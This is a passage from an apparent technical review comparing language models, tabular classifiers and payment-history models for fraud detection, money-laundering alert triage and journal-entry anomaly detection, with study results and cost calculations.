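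| Random forest | 0.85 (78%) | 0.52 (82%) | 0.54 (68%) | 0.81 (100%) |
| XGBoost | 0.89 (86%) | 0.50 (92%) | 0.73 (82%) | 0.71 (92%) |
| TabM | 0.85 (79%) | 0.65 (62%) | 0.82 (76%) | 0.92 (85%) |

The language models scored at most 0.09 on every dataset, while the tabular models scored at least 0.50. The comparison in the table is unequal because the tabular models had all the fields and a large set of labelled records to learn from. It still shows how much performance a bank that already has labels would lose by prompting one of these six language models directly.

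Recall alone overstates how well some of the language models detect fraud. Qwen3-Next-80B caught every fraud in PaySim, but its precision and MCC both round to 0.00. With 13 frauds among 8,000 payments, an MCC that low at full recall is possible only if the model flagged more than 95% of the legitimate payments. A bank that flagged everything in the running example would spend $10 million on reviews to prevent $500,000 of fraud.

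Qwen3-14B failed in the opposite way on CCF, where it missed every fraud. Its reported MCC of −0.01 implies that it also flagged at least a hundred or so legitimate payments. Flagging no payments would give an MCC of 0 by convention.

The same model could flag too many records in one dataset and too few in another. Gemma 3-12B flagged 97% of the frauds in CCFRAUD and 1% of those in IEEE-CIS. Its MCC was near zero on both, meaning its flags were almost unrelated to fraud. Readable field names did not solve the problem. CCFRAUD has them throughout, yet the six models' precision there was between 6% and 8%, when flagging every record would give 6%.

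The recall figures for CCF and PaySim are rough because those test sets contain only 14 and 13 frauds. Gemma 3-12B's 7% on CCF means it caught one fraud out of 14. The other two sets have about 480 and 280 frauds, so their results are more reliable. All the figures depend on one cut-off, a score of 4, and a model could still rank records usefully even if that cut-off is badly placed for it.

### Ranking companies, loans and licences

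The probabilities that AlMarri and colleagues collected do allow a test of ranking. Their four models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, are all older than the six above. The models predicted bankruptcy, loan repayment and which finance professionals in Hong Kong would fail to renew their licence within a month (2.1% failed to). None of the tasks was fraud detection.

On bankruptcy, PR-AUC was between 1.05 and 1.54 times the base rate. On licence expiry, it was between 0.86 and 1.38 times the base rate, and two of the four models did worse than a random ranking. On loan repayment, where the maximum possible ratio is 1.25, all four models were between 1.05 and 1.09.

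These models ranked bankruptcies slightly better than chance, but even the best multiple was far below the maximum of about 26. AlMarri and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so a multiple as low as 1.05 on a dataset with 271 bankruptcies may be due to luck.

### A payment without its history

Much of the evidence of fraud is in the customer's past payments, which a single-row prompt leaves out. The SR-Fraud study measured how much this matters by testing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16,140 real payments, 813 of them fraudulent. The models judged each payment first alone, then with up to 15 of the customer's most recent payments and a summary of their timing and amounts, without fraud labels.

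The paper reports precision and recall only as differences from CatBoost, a tree-based model similar to XGBoost. It also gives the share of payments each model flagged, which is enough to recover the approximate values because precision and recall must both give the same number of frauds caught.

| Model | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 5.0% | 32% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4, payment alone | 10.3% | 14% | 28% |
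| GPT-5.4, with history | 8.6% | 20% | 35% |
| Opus 4.5, payment alone | 9.7% | 13% | 25% |
| Opus 4.5, with history | 5.1% | 30% | 30% |
| Sonnet 4.6, payment alone | 2.2% | 24% | 10% |
| Sonnet 4.6, with history | 6.0% | 31% | 37% |

Given only the payment, all three models did better than random flagging, which would have had a precision of about 5% because 5% of the payments were fraudulent. Adding the customer's history improved all three models' precision and recall. It brought Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 roughly level with CatBoost, which had more than 100 fields, including summaries of the customer's past behaviour.

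Tan and colleagues also checked whether the models used the content of the history. For 5,650 payments by customers with at least three earlier payments, they gave Sonnet 4.6 another customer's history. It flagged 60.6% of the payments, compared with 4.5% with the correct history and 1.9% with none. The model was evidently comparing each payment with the history it was given. A database error that mixed up customers could therefore block most of a bank's payments.

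The precision figures are high partly because the researchers removed many legitimate payments from the sample. At the running example's base rate of 0.1%, Sonnet 4.6's precision would be about 0.6% without history and 0.8% with it, while CatBoost's would be 0.9%. All three are below the 2% needed for a review to pay for itself. However, every payment in the sample had already passed the platform's earlier checks, so the remaining frauds were probably harder than average to detect.

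### The frontier models of late 2026

Dou and colleagues ran the most recent test, on models including GPT-6-Astra, Claude-fable-5.1 and Gemini-4-argon. They sampled 10,000 Visa transactions, a tenth of them from a rare class that Visa does not define. The models received each transaction with full descriptions of its fields and gave it a score from 1 to 1,000.

Every frontier model had zero recall at Visa's operational false positive rate, which is also secret. Visa's own production model reached 37.5% on a larger test set. The frontier models' scores were still informative. GPT-6-Astra's scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1, averaged 0.26 for the rare class and 0.09 for the other transactions. PR-AUC also rose with each generation, and GPT-6-Astra did much better than its predecessors.

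A strict limit on false positives can produce this combination. Suppose the limit were 0.05%, which would allow four false positives among the 9,000 ordinary transactions. If five ordinary transactions shared the model's highest score, no threshold would meet the limit, and recall would be zero however good the rest of the ranking was. GPT-6-Astra gave only 266 distinct scores and Claude-fable-5.1 only 114, so ties are likely. Dou and colleagues do not publish the scores, so this is only a possible explanation.

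The test is the best available evidence on current models, but it covers only one company's data and one undefined class, and the models judged each record without examples. A bank also cannot assume that a newer model will do better on its own payments, because in the SR-Fraud study, newer releases of Opus, Sonnet and GPT did worse than the versions in the table above.

### Explanations and what moved the answer

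A language model can give a reason for each flag, which may save an investigator time if the reason is true. AlMarri and colleagues compared their four models' explanations of the fields' influence with SHAP values, which estimate how much each field changed the answer for a given record.

A program calculates SHAP values by starting from a typical record, swapping in the values from the record being explained one field at a time, and measuring how the model's stated probability changes. The effect of a field can depend on which others have already been swapped in, so the program repeats this in several random orders and averages the changes. If swapping in the real address raised the probability by 4 percentage points in one order and by 2 in another, the address field's SHAP value would be 3 points.

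This takes about 440 calls to the model for each loan application. At that rate, explaining the 10,890 payments that the better classifier flags in the running example would take 4.8 million calls, nearly five times as many as classifying all the payments.

For each numerical field, the researchers checked whether higher values tended to raise the model's predicted probability, lower it or do neither. In a separate prompt, they gave the model the field's name and asked whether its impact would be positive, negative or neutral. The model's answer matched the measured effect for 25% to 50% of fields on average, depending on the model. Random guessing among the three answers would match 33%. When the prompt also asked for a reason, the range rose to 29% to 57%. Qwen-2.5-7B answered that the most influential field in its bankruptcy predictions had a positive impact, although higher values strongly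 lowered the predicted probability.

This is good evidence that these four models could not describe their own general behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the reason a model gives for a particular flag, because the prompt asked about each field separately, without showing a record. The method also counts a field as neutral if both very low and very high values raise the risk.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations of individual answers from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the records came from tables about health, income, employment or marketing, and none concerned fraud. A second model saw the first model's answer for one record and had to predict its answer for a similar one, with and without the explanation. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

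gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain was between 11% and 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decided. They also outperformed explanations that other models wrote for the same answers. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer, including 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

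*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, with no record of how it reached that answer. Asking for a reason may also change the decision. A fraud team should therefore test the classifier with the prompt it will use in practice, and treat a stated reason as a lead to check against the financial record.

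### Do field names trigger associations?

AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models' explanations reflect associations with words such as "cash", "profit" and "liabilities", regardless of the data. They propose replacing the field names with neutral labels but did not test this. If they are right, neutral labels should change a model's explanation of a field more than they change the field's effect on its predictions.

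Other studies show that column names affect predictions too. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to predict numbers in 20 scientific datasets. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. With five examples in the prompt, correct names raised the median R² by 0.343 compared with no names, while names attached to the wrong columns raised it by only 0.046. Without examples, R² was below zero even with correct names, so the models' background knowledge alone was not enough to beat guessing the average.

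A model's learned associations can also be wrong for the data at hand. Dou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on Visa's transactions and then changed only the amount range in the text of each record. Moving ordinary transactions from the lowest range to the highest raised their average predicted probability of belonging to the rare class from 0.16 to 0.61, although that class was about equally common in both ranges of the training data. They suggest the model learned to associate large amounts with risk before it saw any Visa data, and they found the same tendency in the best frontier models. GPT-OSS-20B's explanation for the $12 fraud, which cited the low amount as reassuring, fits this pattern.

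Column names may also help because a model recognizes a public dataset from them and recalls rows from its training text. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) therefore also compared real names with numbered columns on newer datasets. The results make memory less likely to be the whole explanation, but according to the paper, hiding names cannot rule memory out.

Whether field names appear to help a language model can depend on what they are compared with. *Beyond Correctness* (Sheem, Lee and colleagues, 2026) re-examined TabLLM, an earlier system that trains a language model on a few labelled rows written as text. On a set of credit applications, ROC-AUC was 0.066 higher with correct names than with shuffled ones, but almost the same with correct names as with neutral labels (a difference of −0.003). The 0.066 gap arose because the shuffled names misled the model. Across nine datasets, correct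 names improved ROC-AUC by an average of 0.088 over neutral labels. Because the effect differs between datasets, a bank has to test its field names against neutral labels on its own records to find out whether they help.

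## Adding past cases, training and other models

A language model given only an instruction and one payment lacks information about what fraud looks like at a particular bank. Past payments with known outcomes contain that information. The bank can include some of them in the prompt or fine-tune the model on them. It can also train a separate classifier on them and use the language model for a different task.

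### How FinFRE-RAG picks its examples

FinFRE-RAG, the method Tan and colleagues propose, puts past cases in the prompt. The preparation happens once, before any payment arrives. A random forest selects ten fields, as it does for the direct prompts. The program standardises each numerical field by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that amounts and counts are on the same scale.

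When a payment arrives, the program filters past records by categorical fields, such as the card type, in order of importance. It keeps the records that match the payment on the most important field, then those that also match on the next, and stops before a field would eliminate every record. It ranks the remaining records by the cosine similarity of their numerical fields to the payment's and puts the top twenty in the prompt, each with a sentence labelling it as fraudulent or not. The new payment comes last, without a label.

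Cosine similarity treats each record's standardised values as an arrow z and measures the angle between two arrows:

similarity = (z₁ · z₂) / (|z₁| × |z₂|)

The result is 1 whenever the arrows point the same way, whatever their lengths. A payment half a standard deviation above average on every field is therefore a perfect match for one five standard deviations above average on every field, although the second is far more unusual. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that another measure might find better neighbours. The category filter also has a weakness, because it can leave fewer than twenty records to rank.

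GPT-OSS-20B raised its score for the $12 Gmail purchase from 2 to 4. Its explanation cited five of the twenty examples as frauds that shared the email provider, the card type and a high value in the masked count C1. It also called the card1 value of 2801 "relatively low", although that number is only a code. The examples gave the model a useful pattern but did not correct its misreading of card1.

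### The gains and the remaining gap

The table gives the MCC on the same test records as in the direct-prompting experiment, where no language model scored above 0.09.

| Model | CCF | CCFRAUD | IEEE-CIS | PaySim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B with examples | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B with examples | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3-12B with examples | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
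| Gemma 3-27B with examples | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with examples | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| GPT-OSS-120B with examples | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| TabM | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Every language model improved on every dataset. On IEEE-CIS, the most realistic of the four, GPT-OSS-120B rose from −0.01 to 0.64, better than the random forest but behind XGBoost (0.73) and TabM (0.82). Larger models were not always better, since Qwen3-Next-80B did worse than Qwen3-14B on all four datasets.

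GPT-OSS-120B had a precision of 64% and a recall of 68% on IEEE-CIS, which implies a false positive rate of about 1.4%. TabM had a precision of 88% and a recall of 76%, which implies a rate of about 0.4%. If each model's error rates held in the running example, the bank would save about $195,000 with GPT-OSS-120B, $255,000 with XGBoost and $335,000 with TabM, before the cost of running the models.

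As with direct prompting, the gap partly reflects the tabular models' access to all the fields. FinFRE-RAG does not require the bank to train a language model, but it needs the same stock of labelled records as competing methods. The random forest that it uses to choose fields is also already a working fraud detector.

### Fewer fields, more neighbours

Tan and colleagues varied the number of fields from 5 to 25 on the CCF and IEEE-CIS datasets. The models did best with a small set of important fields, and adding more did not reliably help.

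The choice of fields strongly affected the results. When the researchers replaced the top ten IEEE-CIS fields with ten random ones, MCC fell from 0.60 to 0.32 for Qwen3-14B, from 0.57 to 0.37 for Gemma 3-12B and from 0.59 to 0.32 for GPT-OSS-20B. The drops were smaller on CCF, which has only 30 fields. This test combines two effects, because the selected fields determine both what appears in the prompt and which neighbours the program finds. Keeping the original neighbours and changing only the fields in the prompt would separate them.

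More neighbours raised MCC on IEEE-CIS from 0.30 to 0.45 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.34 to 0.43 for GPT-OSS-20B. Even the higher scores are well below the 0.60 and 0.59 that these models reach in the main results. The paper does not explain the difference, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Gemma 3 performed worse when the prompt contained too many examples. Tan and colleagues examined its answers and found that it relied mainly on the share of frauds among the new payment's neighbours. Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B also used the differences between the payment and its neighbours.

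### Is the model only counting votes?

Gemma's shortcut resembles a nearest-neighbour vote, a much older method that scores a payment by the share of frauds among its neighbours. Eight frauds among twenty neighbours give a score of 40%. This method needs no language model, and Tan and colleagues did not include it among their baselines.

A vote among the neighbours might have been enough to flag the $12 purchase. If the five examples in the explanation really were frauds, at least a quarter of the twenty neighbours were fraudulent, so a vote with a 25% threshold would have flagged it too. Twenty random IEEE-CIS records would contain fewer than one fraud on average.

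The PaySim results support the same conclusion. In the test set, 11 of the 13 frauds had only fraudulent neighbours, and the other two had only legitimate ones. All six language models caught 11 of the 13 frauds (85%), and a majority vote of the neighbours would have caught the same 11. The models differed only in their false alarms. Gemma 3-12B's precision of 61% implies about seven, while Qwen3-14B's 6% implies roughly 170. Tan and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models sometimes treat harmless differences between a payment and its neighbours as signs of fraud.

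On IEEE-CIS, a payment's neighbours are more often a mix of frauds and legitimate payments, which leaves more for a language model to add. *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (Han and Wu, 2026) tested a plain nearest-neighbour classifier on this dataset, with 4,132 frauds in the test set. The classifier's F1 was 0.44, against 0.61 for XGBoost. GPT-OSS-120B had an F1 of 0.66 in the FinFRE-RAG experiment, but the two tests are not directly comparable, so the language model can't be credited with the whole difference. Han and Wu measured similarity on 50 mixtures of 218 fields, without selecting important fields or filtering by category. XGBoost also scored much higher in the FinFRE-RAG experiment, at 0.74.

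Both studies split the records at random, which probably inflates the results of any method that uses neighbours. A test payment's neighbours may include payments from the same compromised account that are already labelled as fraud, some of them made after the test payment. A bank scoring live payments would not have those labels yet.

A direct test would score each payment by the vote and by the language model, using the same neighbours and setting both thresholds on the same validation records. The comparison matters most for payments with mixed neighbours. For example, the vote gives 30% to every payment with six frauds among its twenty neighbours, so it cannot rank them. If the language model tends to score the frauds among these payments higher than the legitimate ones, it is getting information from the fields that the vote count does not capture. Repeating the comparison for every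 vote count would show how much the model adds to the vote.

Another check is to shuffle the labels among the twenty examples, which keeps the number of frauds the same but breaks the link between labels and records. The scores would stay the same, apart from random variation, if the model only counts labels, but would change if it compares fields. The test should also include a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, using the vote share and the average similarity to the fraudulent and legitimate neighbours. If the regression does as well as the language model, the bank has little reason to send the language model 1,500 to 3,000 tokens for every payment, except perhaps to get an explanation.

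### Fine-tuning on the bank's own labels

Fine-tuning trains the model on past cases instead of putting them in the prompt. Tan and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They trained three models to answer yes or no, each with one pass through the labelled records. The table compares the fine-tuned models with the same models using retrieved examples, and shows the MCC with precision and recall in brackets.

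| Model | CCFRAUD, examples | CCFRAUD, fine-tuned | IEEE-CIS, examples | IEEE-CIS, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.46 (59%, 41%) | 0.52 (62%, 49%) | 0.60 (61%, 63%) | 0.53 (71%, 41%) |
| Gemma 3-12B | 0.57 (60%, 59%) | 0.55 (48%, 69%) | 0.57 (59%, 59%) | 0.44 (72%, 28%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.49 (54%, 49%) | 0.58 (62%, 60%) | 0.59 (54%, 68%) | 0.47 (68%, 34%) |

On IEEE-CIS, fine-tuning raised precision and lowered recall for all three models, and the MCC fell. On CCFRAUD, fine-tuning helped two models and slightly hurt the third. Tan and colleagues conclude that retrieved examples are the more practical choice for now.

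This conclusion depends on the answer format. The models with examples gave a score from 1 to 5, while the fine-tuned ones could only say yes or no. When the researchers also asked the models with examples for a yes or no, the MCC on IEEE-CIS was 0.51 for Qwen3-14B, 0.36 for Gemma 3-12B and 0.40 for GPT-OSS-20B. In this format, the fine-tuned version of each model did better on both IEEE-CIS and CCFRAUD.

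The low recall may also come from the threshold rather than poor learning. If a model learns from unbalanced data and answers yes only when fraud is more likely than not, its effective threshold is about 50%, far above the 2% in the running example. A fair comparison would rank the payments by the probability the fine-tuned model gives to "yes" and let each method use its best threshold.

Fine-tuning makes each prompt much shorter. But a model trained to answer only yes or no does not explain its flags, and the bank has to retrain it on new kinds of fraud. With retrieval, the bank can add newly confirmed cases to the pool immediately.

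### Rewarding correct verdicts

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers it generates itself, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains it on correct answers supplied in advance. *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to online orders from a Chinese payment company. These records suit a language model better than those in IEEE-CIS because they include names, email and delivery addresses, product descriptions and earlier orders linked to the same card or customer.

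For each training order, the model writes several answers, each with a list of risk and trust signals followed by a verdict. A program checks the verdict against the issuing bank's label. It also gives a smaller reward for following the required format. The training method then compares each answer with the others for the same order:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

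Training makes answers that score above the group average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If three of four answers are right, the wrong answer's advantage is negative and three times the size of each right answer's. If all four are right, the order provides no training signal.

The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 4,900 orders from 2023, about half of them fraudulent. They balanced the training set because rewarding accuracy when fraud is rare would favour a model that always answered "legitimate". The test set contained 5,000 orders from the first half of 2024, 9.6% of them fraudulent.

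| Model | Recall, before → after | False positive rate, before → after | F1, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.1% → 43.1% | 33.9% → 10.6% | 0.16 → 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.4% → 42.5% | 79.4% → 10.0% | 0.18 → 0.36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.9% → 46.0% | 50.4% → 12.7% | 0.17 → 0.35 |

Before training, the models flagged frauds only slightly more often than legitimate orders. Larger untrained models did no better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, flagged 31% of the frauds and 30% of the legitimate orders. Most of the untrained models scored below the F1 of 0.175 that flagging every order would give. Training doubled the F1, mainly by removing false alarms.

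A false positive rate of 10% is still very high for payments. At Qwen3-8B's error rates, the bank in the running example would spend $1 million reviewing about 100,000 payments to prevent $212,500 of fraud. The fraud rate in the test is about 140 times that of remote card payments in the EEA.

Lin and colleagues did not test a tabular model on these orders, so it is unclear whether the trained models learned more from the text than XGBoost would have learned from the other fields. They also did not try ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute the gains to the freedom to explore, because a version with a fixed list of signals and short answers reached an F1 of only 0.18 to 0.19. But either the fixed list or the short answers could explain the difference.

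Rewarding correct verdicts did not ensure truthful explanations. A second language model checked the explanations against the order data and failed any that contained a factual error. The pass rates of the two smaller models stayed above 80%, but the 14B model's fell by 46.7 percentage points. One of the 14B model's explanations cited an email address first seen 1,960 days earlier as evidence that the customer had never used the address before. An investigator who trusted this explanation would have mistaken a sign of an established customer for a warning.

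### Triage of money-laundering alerts

A language model can also review records that another system has already flagged. Banks' monitoring systems produce alerts about possible money laundering, and analysts decide whether to dismiss each alert, keep watching the customer or escalate the case. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) built a system to recommend one of these decisions, described in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*.

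The system gathers the bank's policies, the customer's profile, the relevant transactions and similar past cases. The language model recommends a decision and must cite evidence for its claims. A program checks the citations, amounts and dates, and returns faulty answers for correction. The system then changes a fact or removes a piece of evidence and runs the model again. If the stated reason for escalating an alert was one suspicious counterparty, removing that counterparty should change the recommendation or at least the reasons.

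| Method | PR-AUC | Precision for escalation | Recall for escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.41 | 18% | 78% |
| Language model alone | 0.52 | 31% | 60% |
| Boosted trees | 0.63 | 42% | 66% |
| Graph model of linked accounts | 0.69 | 46% | 71% |
| Language model with evidence | 0.71 | 49% | 73% |
| Full system | 0.75 | 53% | 75% |

The language model alone trailed both trained models, and the full system beat them, but the evidence for this ranking is thin. All the main data are synthetic. One dataset contains 20,000 alerts generated from a statistical model of a real bank's records, and another comes from a simulator. Torres and colleagues do not say which dataset produced the results, which language models they used or what share of the alerts deserved escalation. They also give no error ranges, so the system's 0.02 lead over the graph model before the final checks could be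 due to chance.

The full system also had more information than the models it was compared with. The boosted trees received summaries of the transactions, such as amounts and the number of counterparties, while the language model had access to policies and past cases. The component that checks the altered alerts may be a classifier trained on the labels. Measuring the language model's contribution would require giving the boosted trees the outcomes of the same past cases.

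The evidence did make the answers easier to audit. Without it, only 62% of the language model's citations pointed to real evidence, compared with 98% in the full system. That would help a bank that has to document its decisions, even if the ranking of alerts were no better.

### Letting the language model build the classifier

In *SAGE*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write and improve the code that trains an ordinary classifier. The classifier, not the language model, then scores the payment records.

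SAGE starts by condensing the dataset's statistics. For IEEE-CIS, it reduces a description of more than 50,000 tokens to a summary of about 2,000 that covers the fraud rate, missing values and most informative fields. The language model reads this summary, chooses a type of classifier and writes a training script. A program runs the script and measures the results on validation data. The model then diagnoses the weaknesses and edits the code, for up to 20 rounds.

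In one run on IEEE-CIS, the first classifier had a recall of 83% but a precision of only 34%. The language model attributed the low precision to the heavy weight the script placed on fraudulent records during training. It reduced the weight, raised the threshold and added fields such as the logarithm of the amount. Validation F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.69. The next version reached 0.77, but SAGE rejected it because its recall had dropped below the required 75%.

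Across five random splits of IEEE-CIS, SAGE's classifiers had an average MCC of 0.775, against 0.771 for three human data scientists. This difference is smaller than the variation between splits, so the result is a tie. A language model that wrote the code in a single attempt reached only 0.36, so most of the benefit came from testing and revising the code. On PaySim, SAGE scored 0.997 and the data scientists 0.878. SAGE's near-perfect score is probably due largely to the account-balance columns, which the dataset's publishers warn against using.

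This arrangement avoids several problems with prompting. The language model makes about 40 calls while building the classifier and none when a payment arrives, so its cost does not grow with the number of payments. The classifier also uses numeric values directly instead of reading them as text, and masked fields are less of a problem. However, it does not explain its decisions in writing, and the bank still needs labelled records. Chen and colleagues also ran SAGE with a model on their own computers, which would suit a bank that cannot send details of its data to an outside company.

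### Rivals built for tables and payments

Each bank trains XGBoost from scratch. Some newer models are pretrained, as language models are, but on tables or payment histories instead of text.

TabPFN is a tabular foundation model. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, trained in advance on many synthetic tables. Given some labelled rows and a new unlabelled row, it predicts the missing label in a single pass without further training. This is roughly what FinFRE-RAG does, but with columns of numbers instead of sentences. The choice of labelled rows matters here too, and *Data Presentation Over Architecture* (2026) adds that the balance between the two classes in those rows is important when the outcome is rare.

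The results so far come mostly from credit risk. On a large set of company records with few bankruptcies, *V4FinBench* (2026) found that a fine-tuned TabPFN matched or beat boosted trees on ROC-AUC at every forecast horizon. Its F1 was lower than theirs at the shortest horizon and higher at longer ones. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) cautions that current models of this type may not fully handle small datasets and severe imbalance. These results make TabPFN worth testing on payments, but they don't show that it would beat boosted trees there, because fraud is usually rarer than bankruptcy.

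Payment-history models have more direct evidence behind them. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) describe a model that the financial company Revolut trained on 24 billion events from 26 million users. They argue that long prompts and split numbers make text impractical for such histories. PRAGMA instead uses one token for each field name and one for the range a number falls in. It learns by filling in hidden parts of customers' histories, which requires no fraud labels. Revolut publishes only relative improvements, so outsiders cannot compare the model with a prompted language model.

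*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test at the payment company Ant International. The model has about 7 billion parameters. Its inputs are the payment's own fields, the histories of the user, card and device, and the user's links to other users. From June to October 2026, Ant randomly assigned payments to this model, its existing XGBoost model or an older neural network.

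In the first eight weeks, the models scored payments without stopping any. The new model placed 29.8% of the frauds among its top 0.5% of scores, compared with 7.4% for XGBoost and 16.5% for the older network. In the running example, the top 0.5% is 5,000 payments, which cost $50,000 to review. The new model would find 298 frauds among them and prevent $149,000 of losses. XGBoost would find 74 and prevent $37,000, less than the cost of the reviews.

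When the models began to make real decisions, the value of disputed payments, as a share of sales, was 28% lower with the new model than with XGBoost. This is stronger evidence than a test on old records, because the payments were live and the assignment was random. But it comes from the company that built the model, and the report does not list the XGBoost model's fields. Customers may also dispute some of the October payments after the study's cut-off on 25 October, although this should affect all three models similarly.

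The new model also did well with few labels. AlipayHK, one of Ant's businesses, had only 732 frauds in its training data. With a tenth of the labels, the pretrained model put 27.8% of the frauds in its top 0.5% of scores, while the same network without pretraining put 10.4% there using all the labels. A language model's general knowledge ought to be most useful in a new market with few confirmed frauds too, so a bank considering one for such a market should compare it with a model pretrained on payments.

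## Finding anomalies in ledgers without fraud labels

Methods that learn from past cases need records with known outcomes, which an auditor examining a ledger rarely has. Cardholders notice payments they did not make, but few people see a false journal entry, and whoever made it has a strong reason not to report it. When an investigation uncovers fraud, it yields only a few entries from one company, whose accounts and practices differ from those of the auditor's next client. Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, note that real audit data usually has no labels, so they use methods that learn without them and would train a new model for each audit.

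### Journal entry tests

International auditing standards require auditors to test journal entries for signs of material misstatement (an error or fraud large enough to mislead readers of the accounts). The tests are mostly fixed rules. Gronewald and colleagues chose four after interviewing experts. These rules flag the 1,000 largest postings, cash payments above €1,500, entries made ten or more days after the document date, and entries made at weekends or outside working hours.

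They applied these rules to 51,076 entries from a simulated year of bookkeeping at a company that trades in garden tools. They had planted 573 anomalies among the entries by changing details such as the user or the account to create combinations that did not otherwise occur. The rules flagged 10,592 entries, about a fifth of the ledger. These included all 573 anomalies, so the precision was 5.4%.

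The perfect recall is uninformative because the researchers planted anomalies only among entries that the rules would flag. The experiment measures how many false alarms such rules produce, but not how much fraud they miss.

### How an Isolation Forest works

An Isolation Forest is a standard way to find unusual rows without labels. It measures how easily random splits separate one row from the rest. To build each tree, the algorithm picks a random field and splits the rows at a random value between that field's minimum and maximum. It splits each part the same way until every row is alone.

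Suppose all the amounts in a ledger lie between €100 and €500, except for one of €90,000. A random cut on the amount has a 99.6% chance of falling between €500 and €90,000, which isolates the large entry immediately. An entry of €300 has many close neighbours, so isolating it takes many more cuts.

The program builds hundreds of trees and averages the number of cuts, h, that each row needs. The usual score compares h with c, the average number of cuts expected for a tree of that size:

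score = 2^(−h / c)

Trees are commonly built on 256 rows, which makes c about 10. A row that takes three cuts on average to isolate then scores about 0.8, and a row that takes ten scores about 0.5.

A high anomaly score means that few other entries have similar values. The entry could be fraudulent, but it could also be a typing error or the company's only property purchase that year. A bookkeeper who enters a false €300 invoice every month would probably go undetected, because those entries resemble ordinary invoices and one another.

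On the simulated ledger, the forest found 554 of the 573 anomalies and raised 5,546 false alarms, so its precision was 9%. When Gronewald and colleagues added the rules' results as extra fields, the forest found all 573 with 1,881 false alarms, and precision rose to 23%. The added fields were bound to help, because every planted anomaly had triggered a rule.

### AuditCopilot on the synthetic ledger

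Kadir and colleagues tested six language models on 5,000 entries from this synthetic dataset, 50 of them anomalies. Their system, AuditCopilot, prompts the models without fine-tuning them. The last column of the table is recalculated from the published counts.

| Method | Anomalies found, of 50 | False positives | Reported precision | Precision for anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal entry tests | 50 | 942 | 0.53 | 5.0% |
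| Isolation Forest | 50 | 169 | 0.61 | 22.8% |
| Gemma-2B | 49 | 685 | 0.53 | 6.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 50 | 68 | 0.71 | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 78 | 0.67 | 33.3% |
| Mistral-8B | 48 | 12 | 0.90 | 80.0% |
| Mistral Small 22B | 49 | 711 | 0.53 | 6.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 466 | 0.55 | 9.7% |

The reported precision is a macro average over both classes. Mistral-8B's 0.90 is the average of 80.0% for anomalies and 99.96% for normal entries. GPT-5-mini scored 0.55 even though more than nine in ten of its flags were wrong. Random flagging would score about 0.50, because 99% of the entries are normal.

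The reported recall is also an average over both classes, so it is 0.90 for the journal entry tests even though they found every anomaly. Gronewald and colleagues state that they average this way because normal entries are so much more common. The AuditCopilot paper does the same without saying so.

Kadir and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that language models consistently outperform both the rules and classical machine learning. All six models raised fewer false alarms than the rules, but three raised more than the Isolation Forest's 169 without finding any more anomalies. Of the other three, Gemma-7B found all 50 anomalies, Mistral-8B missed two and Llama-3.1-8B missed 11.

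The Isolation Forest in this comparison probably had the rules' results among its input fields. Its 100% recall and 3.4% false positive rate are close to the 100% and 3.7% that Gronewald and colleagues reported for a version with those results. Their version without them had a false positive rate of 11%.

The language models also had the rules' results. Their prompt listed five indicators, such as weekend entry, and instructed them to report an anomaly only if two or more were triggered. A short program could apply that instruction without error. If all six models had followed it in the same way, they would have flagged the same entries, but the number of flags ranged from 60 for Mistral-8B to 760 for Mistral Small.

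Some of that spread may come from an ambiguity in the prompt. An entry has two or three lines, each with its own indicators, so a model could count one weekend entry as one trigger or as three. In any case, the test mostly measures how each model applied a counting rule, so it is weak evidence that a language model can recognise a suspicious entry from its accounts, amounts and memo.

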